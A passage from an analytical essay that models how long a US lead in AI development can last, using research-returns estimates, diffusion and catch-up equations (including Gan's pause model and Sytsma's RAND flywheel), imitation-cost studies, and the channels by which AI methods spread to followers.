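The larger problem for the private view is that the United States already has a large compute advantage but only a modest lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that disputes that a lead in AI can be durable, puts the American advantage in AI computing infrastructure at about tenfold. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. If methods stayed private, a tenfold compute advantage would give a lag of about 23 months, yet Anthropic describes the current lead as "at least several months". Some of the shortfall may arise because the real compute ratio is smaller, since China's official supply excludes smuggled and rented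 chips, and some because the compute advantage is too recent to have had its full effect. The rest has to come from methods that reached China without independent discovery. The equation with no spillovers is therefore more accurate as an upper bound on the effect of a compute advantage than as a description of the present.

### What the estimates of r rest on

The time lag may not depend on r, but the ratio of effective compute depends on it strongly. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research, which works if both have grown at steady rates for long enough. Erdil and colleagues also use more careful methods, and report the estimates below for several kinds of software. The last column applies the central estimate to a leader with ten times the follower's research and training compute.

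| Field | Measure of research | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Long-run ratio of effective compute, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 67 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 120 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 270 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 380 |
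| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 35,000 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals. Even within computer vision, the interval spans long-run ratios from about 66 to 2,600.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with a public record of its strength and of the tests that volunteers' computers run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They rejected the hypothesis that testing has no effect on progress (p = 0.004), and a model with research as an input predicted later progress slightly better than one in which progress does not depend on research. This is some of the most direct evidence that progress in software is endogenous, and the computing used for these tests is similar to an AI company's research compute. But it is weak evidence that testing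 causes progress, because volunteers may run more tests when the engine is improving quickly and the work looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

Chess also shows that the simple method can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full record.

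For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they combined with broad starting assumptions about λ and β. The resulting estimates of r are much narrower than the range of 0.03 to 38 that those assumptions alone imply, but one figure per field cannot show whether the equation is right. Even the survey's test of productivity in the whole American economy, which used 67 years of data, could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers has no effect (p = 0.13). Research and productivity had risen together so steadily that the data held about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. If research matters at all, data of this kind can help estimate r, but they reveal little about β. They are therefore more informative about the ceiling on a lead than about how fast a leader approaches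 it.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from these estimates and give the most weight to computer vision. They raise the estimate by up to a factor of two to include gains beyond better training methods, such as fine-tuning and faster ways to run a model. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss could add another factor of two. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which may explain much of their success. These adjustments are judgments, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the equation itself could be wrong.

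Neither range gives quite the r needed to forecast leads. Eth and Davidson want to know what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, so they try to take out the contribution of growing compute. A forecast of a lead that comes from compute has to include that contribution, which author counts don't measure. The choice of input changes r considerably. The online post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that AI algorithms improve 3- to 4-fold a year while research labor grows 1.6-fold and hardware 4-fold. Attributing all of the improvement to labor gives an r between 2.3 and 2.9, while attributing it all to hardware gives an r between 0.8 and 1.0.

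Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers and experimental compute instead of choosing between them. They take each input to grow about threefold a year and efficiency to rise threefold a year, which gives an r of about 1. But they lack data on how companies divide their spending between the two inputs, and they list a newer estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. With the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1, and the long-run ratio for a tenfold compute advantage would rise from 100 to more than 1,000.

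Using an r for combined inputs also assumes that the leader has more of every input. If it has ten times the follower's compute but no more researchers, its advantage in total research is less than tenfold. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two thirds in AI research and labor the rest. With those weights, a leader with ten times the compute has a 4.6-fold advantage in research, so at r = 1 the long-run ratio of effective compute is 46 instead of 100.

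Finally, nearly all of these figures describe whole fields, where researchers read each other's papers and use each other's code. The equation for a private lead needs the r of one developer working alone. Dividing a developer's efficiency gains by the growth of its own research could overstate this r, because some of the gains may come from other developers' ideas. Suppose a company's efficiency and research compute both triple every year, which suggests an r of 1. If the company would have achieved only half of that efficiency growth (in logs) on its own, its r is 0.5, and a tenfold compute advantage supports a 32-fold lead in effective compute rather than a hundredfold one.

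## The view that gains spill over in part: when gaps close and when they widen

A lead would consist only of compute if every method reached every developer at once. With no spillover at all, a tenfold American compute advantage would imply that China lags by about two years, but observers describe the American lead in months. Methods probably spill over in part, and a single equation covers every case from no spillover to complete spillover.

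### The gap equation

Let G be the log gap in methods alone, ln(A₁/A₂), leaving training compute aside for now. The leader's own research raises its efficiency at the logarithmic rate g_L, and the follower's own research raises its efficiency at the rate g_F. Spillovers close a share δ of the remaining gap per unit of time. Then

dG/dt = g_L − g_F − δG.

The spillover term is proportional to G because a follower can only copy what it does not already have. When the gap is small, copying adds little. As the gap grows, copying adds more, until it offsets the leader's faster research. Setting the left side to zero gives the gap at which this happens:

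G* = (g_L − g_F)/δ.

From any starting gap G₀, the gap approaches this level along the path G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)e^(−δt).

Suppose the leader's own research would triple its efficiency every year and the follower's would double. The difference g_L − g_F is ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.405. If δ is 0.5 per year, G* is 0.81, and the leader ends up about 2.25 times as efficient as the follower. If δ is 2 per year, the leader ends up only about 1.2 times as efficient. Without spillovers, the ratio would grow by 50% every year indefinitely.

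| δ per year | Share of the remaining gap that spillovers close in a month | Long-run efficiency ratio | Time lag in methods | Time to get halfway to the long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 5.1 | 18 months | 33 months |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.25 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 8% | 1.5 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 15% | 1.2 | 2 months | 4 months |

In the long run, the follower's efficiency also triples every year, whatever the value of δ. Its own research accounts for 63% of this growth (in logs) and spillovers for the other 37%. Faster spillovers keep the follower closer to the leader, which leaves less to copy, so its long-run growth rate stays the same. Two developers can therefore improve at the same rate even if one is better at research.

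A follower that did no research of its own would be 1/δ years behind the leader, which is two years if δ is 0.5 and six months if δ is 2.

So far the growth rates g_L and g_F are fixed numbers. To make research endogenous, replace them with the growth rates from the Jones equation, θR₁^λ/A₁^β for the leader and θR₂^λ/A₂^β for the follower. Suppose the leader has c times the follower's research compute, and efficiency grows at the rate g for both developers in the long run. The gap then settles where

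g(1 − e^(βG)/c^λ) = δG.

If δ is zero, this gives the private ceiling of c^r. As δ becomes very large, G goes to zero. The table below shows the cases in between for a leader with ten times the research and training compute, with λ = β = 1 and all compute tripling every year.

| δ per year | Efficiency ratio | Ratio of effective compute | Time lag | Share of the follower's efficiency growth that comes from spillovers |
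|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (private) | 10 | 100 | 25 months | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 39 | 20 months | 61% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 15 months | 84% |
| Unlimited (shared) | 1 | 10 | 13 months | 90% |

Even slow leakage removes much of the leader's advantage in methods. But it does not reduce the leader's tenfold advantage in training compute, so the lag never falls below 13 months in this example. Spillovers also replace some of the progress the follower would have made itself, because it can't discover methods it has already copied, and further gains take more research.

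### When a gap widens without limit

In the gap equation, a faster leader gets a larger lead but not an endlessly growing one. Suppose both developers' own growth rates double, so that the leader's research alone would raise its efficiency ninefold a year and the follower's fourfold. With δ still at 0.5, the long-run ratio rises from 2.25 to about 5, and then stops. The time lag doesn't change at all. (Whether δ would stay the same if AI systems did the research is another matter.)

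For the gap to widen without limit, the gap itself has to speed up the leader. Let k be the extra growth the leader gains over the follower for each unit of G. The equation becomes

dG/dt = g_L − g_F + (k − δ)G.

If k is smaller than δ, the gap still settles, at (g_L − g_F)/(δ − k). If k is larger than δ, each increase in the gap causes a bigger one. The two cases can look similar for a while. In the example with δ = 0.5, suppose the developers start with equal methods. After two years, the leader is 2.1 times as efficient if k = 0.4 and 2.5 times as efficient if k = 0.6. After ten years, the ratios are 13 and roughly 1,000.

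Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes this kind of argument about whole economies. After AI matches human abilities, growth may get faster as an economy gets larger. The country with the larger economy would then grow faster (k would be positive) and could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. The essay presents as fairly convincing the objection that countries behind the leader might keep up by copying its technology. In terms of the equation, δ may exceed k.

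For research on AI methods, k could be positive or negative. If ideas get harder to find (β above zero), being ahead slows the leader down, which makes k negative unless something outweighs this effect, such as better models that do more of the research or bring in money for more chips.

### Catching up with a leader that stops

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on agreements to pause AI development, uses a close relative of the gap equation to work out how long a leader could halt before a rival caught up. Gan measures the leader's capability on an index, F, which is 0 when AI automates machine learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability, F_B, rises at the rate

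dF_B/dt = a_B e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research:

- a_B is its initial pace, as measured at an index of 0.
- e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so capacity doubles once a year.
- φ is the productivity of research, which rises as AI models take on more of the work. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold between 0 and 1.

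The second term is diffusion from the leader, which stops when the follower catches up. The gap is the distance D = F − F_B, not a log ratio. D would behave like a log gap if the index rose in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, but Gan does not assume that it does. A forecaster therefore can't put Gan's δ directly into the equation for G.

Suppose that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and that the leader halts when the gap is D₀. The gap then changes at the rate −a − δD. Own research closes the same distance every month, while diffusion closes a share of whatever remains. The follower catches up after a time

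T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δD₀/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader until then, it was moving at a speed of a + δD₀, and its time lag was D₀/(a + δD₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

T/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

This is always greater than 1, so catching up takes longer than the lag suggests. When u is 3.9, for example, it takes twice as long, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and the second half in more than eight, because its speed falls by about four fifths as it runs out of things to copy. A follower that did no research of its own would get close to the leader but never fully catch up.

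Halting the leader therefore slows the follower too. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses this point to support slowing American companies. It argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse American algorithms to steal. It adds that slowing down while rapidly improving security could even increase the American lead, since American companies are currently far from secure against theft by states.

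If the leader slows down to a steady speed ν instead of stopping, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ, which has the same form as G*. The follower eventually overtakes if ν is less than a, but never does if ν is at least a, however fast diffusion is, because diffusion can only bring it close and it needs its own research to pass the leader. Even a leader that stays ahead loses part of its safety margin if it moves more slowly than a + δD₀, because the gap and the time the follower would need to close it both shrink.

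In Gan's calibration, the leader devotes half its compute to capability research at full speed, but needs only about 0.86% to stay ahead. If it uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### What the calibration rests on

Gan calibrates the model to a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the calibrated model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap a month through diffusion, which supplies 81% of its initial progress.

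Nobody measured that 81%. Both targets come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote that the American lead "seems like" four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gave no calculation for either figure, and it developed its proposals in about a week. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and shows how much the result depends on them. In the version with constant speeds, and with a catch-up time of 12 months throughout, the share varies widely over the range of leads that the AI Futures Project considers plausible:

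| Lag before the halt | Catch-up time divided by lag | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% |

The calibration also implies that, at the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. Under Gan's assumption about returns to research compute, a developer with 1.7% of the leader's compute would match that pace. This looks too low if the follower is China, since a common estimate of the American compute advantage is about tenfold, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at about 32% of the leader's pace. Gan also reports results for 27% and 42%, keeping the lag at six months. At 27%, diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress and the catch-up time is 9.1 months. At 42%, diffusion supplies 41% and the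 catch-up time is 7.6 months. A tenfold compute advantage therefore fits a catch-up time of eight or nine months better than one of a year, unless Chinese companies get much less research out of each chip.

The catch-up time can also change while the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both sides agree to stop improving their models but continue to install chips. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months, because its additional compute speeds up its own research. A lead in capability is therefore a poor guide to how much time the leader has, unless one also knows how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

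### Hardware limits compared with secrecy

A leader that wants to stay ahead can try to limit the follower's research, for instance through export controls on chips, or limit diffusion by guarding its methods and models better. Gan compares the two by their effect on the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader:

| Change | Catch-up time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | |
| The follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 1.3 months |
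| The follower's own research runs 25% slower | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 2.9 months |

The comparison that makes secrecy seem more than twice as effective as hardware limits is uneven. Halving the diffusion rate takes effect immediately, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity only reduces what it adds later, so it has little effect within a year. A fairer comparison would halve the follower's research speed from the start. In the constant-speed version with a six-month lag, halving either research speed or diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.4.

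Gan derives a rule for small changes. Cutting the follower's research speed by 10% adds about a tenth of its lag to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, each cut adds 0.6 months. If the lag is really four months, the research cut adds 0.4 months and the diffusion cut adds 0.8. If it is eight months, the research cut adds 0.8 months and the diffusion cut adds 0.4. Which cut works better depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which is the most uncertain number in the calibration.

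If the leader keeps racing and both developers move at constant speeds, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, where ν is the leader's speed, a is the follower's own research speed and δ is the diffusion rate. With the same parameters, halving diffusion doubles this gap, while halving the follower's research speed widens it by only about 13%, because the follower makes up for most of its lost research by copying more. Secrecy is therefore more effective than slowing the follower's research for a leader that intends to keep racing, but the two measures are about equally effective for a leader that wants to buy time for a pause.

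Hardware limits also reduce the follower's training compute, an effect that a single capability index cannot separate out. Halving that compute adds 0.69 to the log gap in effective compute, and leaked methods do not close that part of the gap. In practice the two measures may overlap, since a company short of chips may struggle to test and use the methods it copies. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either measure.

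### A lead that feeds on deployment and investment

In Gan's model, compute grows at a given rate whatever happens in the race. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, lets the leader's economic success pay for more hardware. The report models two economies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it treats as AI that can replace human labor in any task. It follows three log gaps between them:

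- x is the gap in technology quality, or how much each unit of labor produces, whether human or AI.
- z is the gap in deployment, or how widely each economy uses AI.
- h is the gap in the hardware available to run it.

Together with capital, these determine the income gap y. The three gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = s_x + n_x x + b min(z, h)

dz/dt = s_z + n_z z + ρx − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = s_h + n_h h + μy

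The s terms are a temporary head start, which fades after some months. Each n is the net effect of a gap on its own growth, so n_x corresponds to k − δ in the gap equation. It is negative if copying outweighs any self-reinforcement. (Sytsma writes the n coefficients as λ and b as β, letters that have other meanings in the Jones equation.)

The remaining coefficients link the gaps to each other. Running AI widely generates data and experience that improve it, at a rate b. Better AI spreads further through the economy, at a rate ρ. A higher income pays for more hardware, at a rate μ. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, deployment falls back towards the hardware limit at a rate τ, and only the AI that runs produces learning.

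Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, x and z depend only on each other. With capital that adjusts quickly, both gaps shrink to zero if two conditions hold:

n_x + n_z < 0 and n_x n_z > bρ.

Mathematicians call these the trace and determinant conditions, after the properties of the coefficient matrix that they restrict. The trace condition requires the gaps to decay on average, ignoring their effects on each other. The determinant condition limits those effects. Suppose the leader is ahead by x in quality. This raises its lead in deployment until decay offsets the effect, at z = ρx/|n_z|. Learning from that deployment lead widens the quality gap at the rate bρx/|n_z|, while diffusion narrows it at the rate |n_x|x. The gap grows if the first rate exceeds the second.

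A lead can therefore widen even while the follower steadily copies the leader's technology. If each gap would halve in five years on its own, both n coefficients are about −0.14, and their product is about 0.02. Setting b and ρ to 0.15 each is then enough to make the gaps widen, because their product is 0.0225. Sytsma's illustration of this "development flywheel" uses much larger values, with b = ρ = 0.9 and n_x = n_z = −0.2. If hardware never ran short, the log gaps would then double about once a year.

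Hardware usually does run short, which slows the process but need not stop it. The leader can then deploy only as much AI as its hardware allows, and the loop runs through investment instead: better technology raises income, income buys hardware, and hardware allows more deployment and learning. The lead diverges if

bμ > n_x(n_h + μ).

In the flywheel illustration, n_h is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the log gaps take about four and a half years to double instead of one. Sytsma concludes that a hardware shortage can protect a leader, because a poorer follower takes longer to buy the hardware it needs.

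In a shorter article of the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma applies this to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's efficient models narrowed the gap in capability but did not close the gaps between countries in AI use and infrastructure, so capabilities could converge while incomes do not. The argument depends heavily on b and ρ, for which Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent.

### What the simulations found

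Because many of the coefficients are unknown, Sytsma drew them uniformly at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and economies in which capital adjusts quickly or slowly. Sytsma classed a run as convergent if its gaps would eventually close, and counted separately the divergent runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If their incomes start equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

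| Head start | Convergent runs, fast capital | Convergent runs, slow capital | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start barely changes whether a lead eventually closes, because it sets only the initial size of the gaps, and whether they grow depends on the coefficients. It does make a divergent lead larger by year 20. Slow capital mostly delays divergence.

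The 80% figure in the table mostly reflects the range chosen for n_x, so it is not the probability that AI leads will diverge. Sytsma drew n_x from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range lies above zero, where the technology gap adds to itself faster than diffusion closes it, and all of those runs diverge whatever the other coefficients are.

The same coefficient also explains most of the extreme outcomes. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 1,942 had a positive n_x. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive n_x, so roughly 78% of those reached the gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Investment in hardware caused 80 of the 82 extreme cases without a positive n_x. The development flywheel alone caused only two, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. Extreme cases with a positive n_x took a median of about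 10 years to reach the gap, against about 14.5 years for the others. In the model, a lead can therefore diverge without self-improving AI, but in these simulations it rarely becomes extreme that way.

Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 for n_x from AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that a leader with automated research would progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. Half of this extra growth is assumed to matter for the quality of technology, and a quarter of that half to survive diffusion, which leaves 0.53. This number is extra growth for the leader, so it belongs with g_L in the gap equation. Using it as the strength of feedback from the gap, as Sytsma does, is valid only if the leader's extra speed increases in proportion to its lead. If automation instead gives the leader a fixed boost,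 diffusion eventually offsets it and the gap settles at a finite size.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. The stronger of two responses, "full-stack denial", hampers both the leader's technical progress and its hardware expansion. Its most forceful version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases where n_x was not positive, but in only 12% of those where it was. That version lowers n_x by 0.06, too little to make a strongly positive coefficient negative. Responding before the gap reached fivefold worked better, and a mild early response could be more effective than a strong late one.

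All of these results assume that the equations remain linear however large the gaps become. Sytsma describes this as an approximation around a reference point, and notes that diffusion might speed up when gaps are large, since there is more to gain from imitation, and slow down when they are small. If catching up gets easier as the gap grows, a gap that would have grown without limit instead settles at a very large but finite size. For example, suppose the technology gap x grows at the rate 0.2x, minus an additional catch-up effect of 0.05x². It stops growing at x = 4, where the leader's technology is about 55 times as productive as the follower's.

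### What each model takes as given

The two models use a similar diffusion term but differ in almost everything that drives the leader.

| | Gan | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or hardware | Grows at a fixed rate | Grows faster for the side with the higher income |
| Research by each side | Separate for leader and follower, and faster with more compute and better AI | Part of the net effect of the technology gap |
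| Learning from deployment | None | Improves technology |
| Diffusion | A fixed share of the gap each month | Part of a fixed net rate for each gap |
| End of the race | When a developer reaches the top of the index | None, though the simulations stop after 20 years |

Gan's model is therefore more useful for studying how long a leader could pause, and Sytsma's for studying whether a lead could finance its own growth. Neither model can separate the effect of a company's research compute on its efficiency from that of its training compute. The gap equation with Jones growth rates is a better starting point for forecasting effective compute over the next few years, although it leaves out the revenue and investment that Sytsma includes.

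δ is a fixed input in both models, though the leader can lower it by keeping secrets and the follower can raise it by spending more on imitation. It may also affect how hard the leader works. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another paper by Gan, companies choose how fast to do research. If all of them publish their findings immediately, they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because no company can get ahead and each still bears the risks that its research adds. This result covers only complete and immediate sharing, so it does not establish that somewhat faster diffusion would slow a leader.

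Diffusion in these models also runs only from leader to follower, though followers make discoveries too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates two-way exchange between competing blocs. In that model, progress sustains itself if each advance leads, on average, to more than one further advance. In its scenario of global competition, neither bloc reaches this threshold alone, but transfers between them raise the combined average to about 1.15. The scenario is meant to isolate a mechanism, not to forecast what countries will do. If the mechanism is real, a leader that cuts off all exchange may protect its lead but slow its own progress.

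## The case for followers: copying costs less than discovering

The diffusion rate δ stands for the work a follower must do to find out what the leader did, understand it and get it running on its own chips. This usually takes less work than the original discovery, because the follower can skip ideas that the leader tried and dropped. The same amount of research may therefore advance a follower further than a leader, which would help explain how a developer with far less compute can stay only months behind.

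### Why copying slows as the gap closes

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from American farmers. Farmers with more education adopted new techniques earlier, probably because they could tell sooner which ones would pay. Nelson and Phelps first tried a model in which users always trail the best technology by a fixed number of years. They found this unsatisfactory, since people should adopt faster when the techniques they are not yet using offer more profit. Their second model makes progress proportional to the gap:

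dA/dt = κ(T − A).

Here A is the technology in use, T is the best technology known and κ is the speed of adoption, which rises with education. T grows at a fixed rate g whatever anyone does. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of κ(T/A − 1), so technology in use improves quickly when it is far behind and slowly when it is close. In the long run it grows exactly as fast as T, and

T/A = 1 + g/κ.

Suppose the frontier triples every year and κ is 1. A follower that makes no discoveries of its own then settles at a little under half the frontier level, about eight months behind. If the frontier improves ninefold a year instead, the ratio of the frontier's level to the follower's rises from 2.1 to 3.2, but the lag falls to about six months.

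This model has no price for copying. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, a paper they published in a journal two years later, added one. Copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, but its cost tends to rise as the follower catches up. If B is the share of the leader's ideas that the follower already has, the cost of copying one more is

v = ηB^σ,

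where η is the cost when almost nothing is left to copy and σ sets how steeply the cost climbs. With σ at 1, a follower that has 10% of the leader's ideas pays a ninth of what it would pay at 90%. A fixed budget therefore buys less and less progress, until the follower improves only as fast as the leader and the gap stops closing.

### What imitation costs in practice

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs in 1981. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries how much it cost and how long it took to legally imitate 48 new products. According to Mansfield's (1984) summary in *R&D and Innovation*, imitation on average cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. Patents provided little protection, as competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

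Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* shows that the cost ratio varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, it was below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent disclosed. Nobody had yet produced an imitation of 14 of the 48 products, so their cost ratios are the innovators' own estimates.

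At a ratio of 0.65, a dollar spent on imitation achieves about one and a half times as much as a dollar spent on innovation. That would not be nearly enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute. But the ratio may be a poor guide to AI methods, because Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, which an imitator also has to pay for. They also cover only products that reached the market, so they leave out what innovators spent on failed projects.

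By one estimate, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which gives a rough lower bound on the share of a leader's compute that a follower in AI needs. A follower that somehow knew everything OpenAI learned from the other 90% could match the final runs with a tenth of OpenAI's compute. If it had to repeat a third of the other work, it would need 40%. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore keep pace only if it did no research at all and still understood everything it copied.

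### A follower needs research to copy research

That last condition is the hardest to meet. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply outside knowledge, which they call absorptive capacity, depends largely on what it already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. According to several earlier studies they cite, firms that conduct their own research are also better at using other people's. A firm that neglects a field early on may later be unable to enter it.

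Research therefore produces both new ideas and the ability to use existing ones. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) shows that spillovers can encourage research if a firm needs to do research to learn from its competitors. This reverses the standard result in economics that spillovers discourage research because competitors share the benefits. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel) applies this idea to gaps between countries. Spillovers help followers move towards the frontier, but followers with little absorptive capacity cannot use new knowledge and may fall further behind.

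In the gap equation, absorptive capacity makes δ depend on the follower's own research, which changes the comparison between chip controls and secrecy. In Gan's example with constant speeds, halving the follower's research speed while leaving δ unchanged raised the time it needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to about 16.4. If diffusion slows in proportion to the follower's research, both terms halve and catching up takes 24 months. If diffusion falls only with the square root of research speed, catching up takes about 20 months. Nobody has measured this relationship for AI companies, but if δ falls at all when the follower's research slows, limits on research compute are more effective than they are in models with a fixed δ.

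### When a follower is too far behind

Nelson and Phelps's equation always rescues a follower, because the pull of the frontier grows without limit as the gap widens. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, compare it with a logistic law, under which copying adds

κ(1 − A₂/A₁)

to the follower's growth rate. This can never exceed κ, however much there is to copy. The table shows how much growth each law adds when its coefficient is 1 per year. The middle column is the spillover term from the gap equation, which turns out to be an intermediate case of the general formula that Benhabib and Spiegel use.

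| Leader's efficiency divided by follower's | Nelson and Phelps | Gap equation | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The three laws are hard to tell apart while the gap is small, but their predictions differ if progress speeds up. Suppose again that the leader's own research would triple its efficiency every year and the follower's would double. With every coefficient set to 0.5, the leader ends up 1.8 times as efficient as the follower under Nelson and Phelps's law, 2.25 times under the gap equation and 5.3 times under the logistic law. If both developers' own growth rates double, the first two ratios rise to 2.6 and 5.1. Under the logistic law, the gap no longer stabilizes, and the ratio eventually grows by about 36% every year.

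The difference comes from the cost of copying the oldest ideas. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's cost function, a follower that is very far behind copies almost for free. Benhabib and Spiegel get the logistic law by assuming that even the easiest idea costs η and that costs rise from there. A wider gap may also raise a follower's costs. In *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019), innovation becomes more expensive for followers as the leader moves ahead, because they run into more of its patented knowledge.

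Benhabib and Spiegel tested the laws on productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favored the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to grow faster than the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind. But their main estimate distinguishes the logistic law from the intermediate one only at the 10% significance level, and the distinction disappears when they use average schooling over the period instead of schooling at the start.

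National schooling is also a weak proxy for what an AI company needs. Old AI methods are well documented and many engineers know them, so a new developer can learn them cheaply, but training a large model is still expensive. A company is therefore more likely to be held back by a lack of compute than a lack of ideas, at least as long as the important ideas spread to other companies.

### How methods and capabilities reach AI followers

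Developers get ideas from each other in several ways, and some bring much more than an idea.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs compute for |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Methods | Testing them and training a model |
| Hiring | Methods, including unpublished ones, and knowledge of what failed | Testing them and training a model |
| Open weights | A finished model and its design | Running and adapting it, or training a better one |
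| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Part of a finished capability | A model of its own to train, and the training |
| Knowing that something can be done | A reason to search | The search and training a model |

Published research can spare followers very expensive experiments. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 online post, suggests that nobody found the Chinchilla rule until 2022 partly because finding it took many massive training runs. Once the rule was public, anyone could apply it without repeating those runs, though applying it to a large model still takes a large training run.

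Companies can gain the know-how that Mansfield found missing from patents by hiring people who have it, but those people may not move from leaders to followers. Aghion and Jaravel report that skilled workers in the United States tend to move from less advanced states to more advanced ones. If AI researchers similarly prefer the company with the best models and the most chips, hiring may help the leader learn from followers as much as the reverse.

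A developer that downloads an open-weight model gets all of its capabilities in a day, without spending anything on training. To improve on them, the developer needs the money to train the model further or build a larger one. Followers also depend on other developers continuing to publish their weights. Anthropic says Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves.

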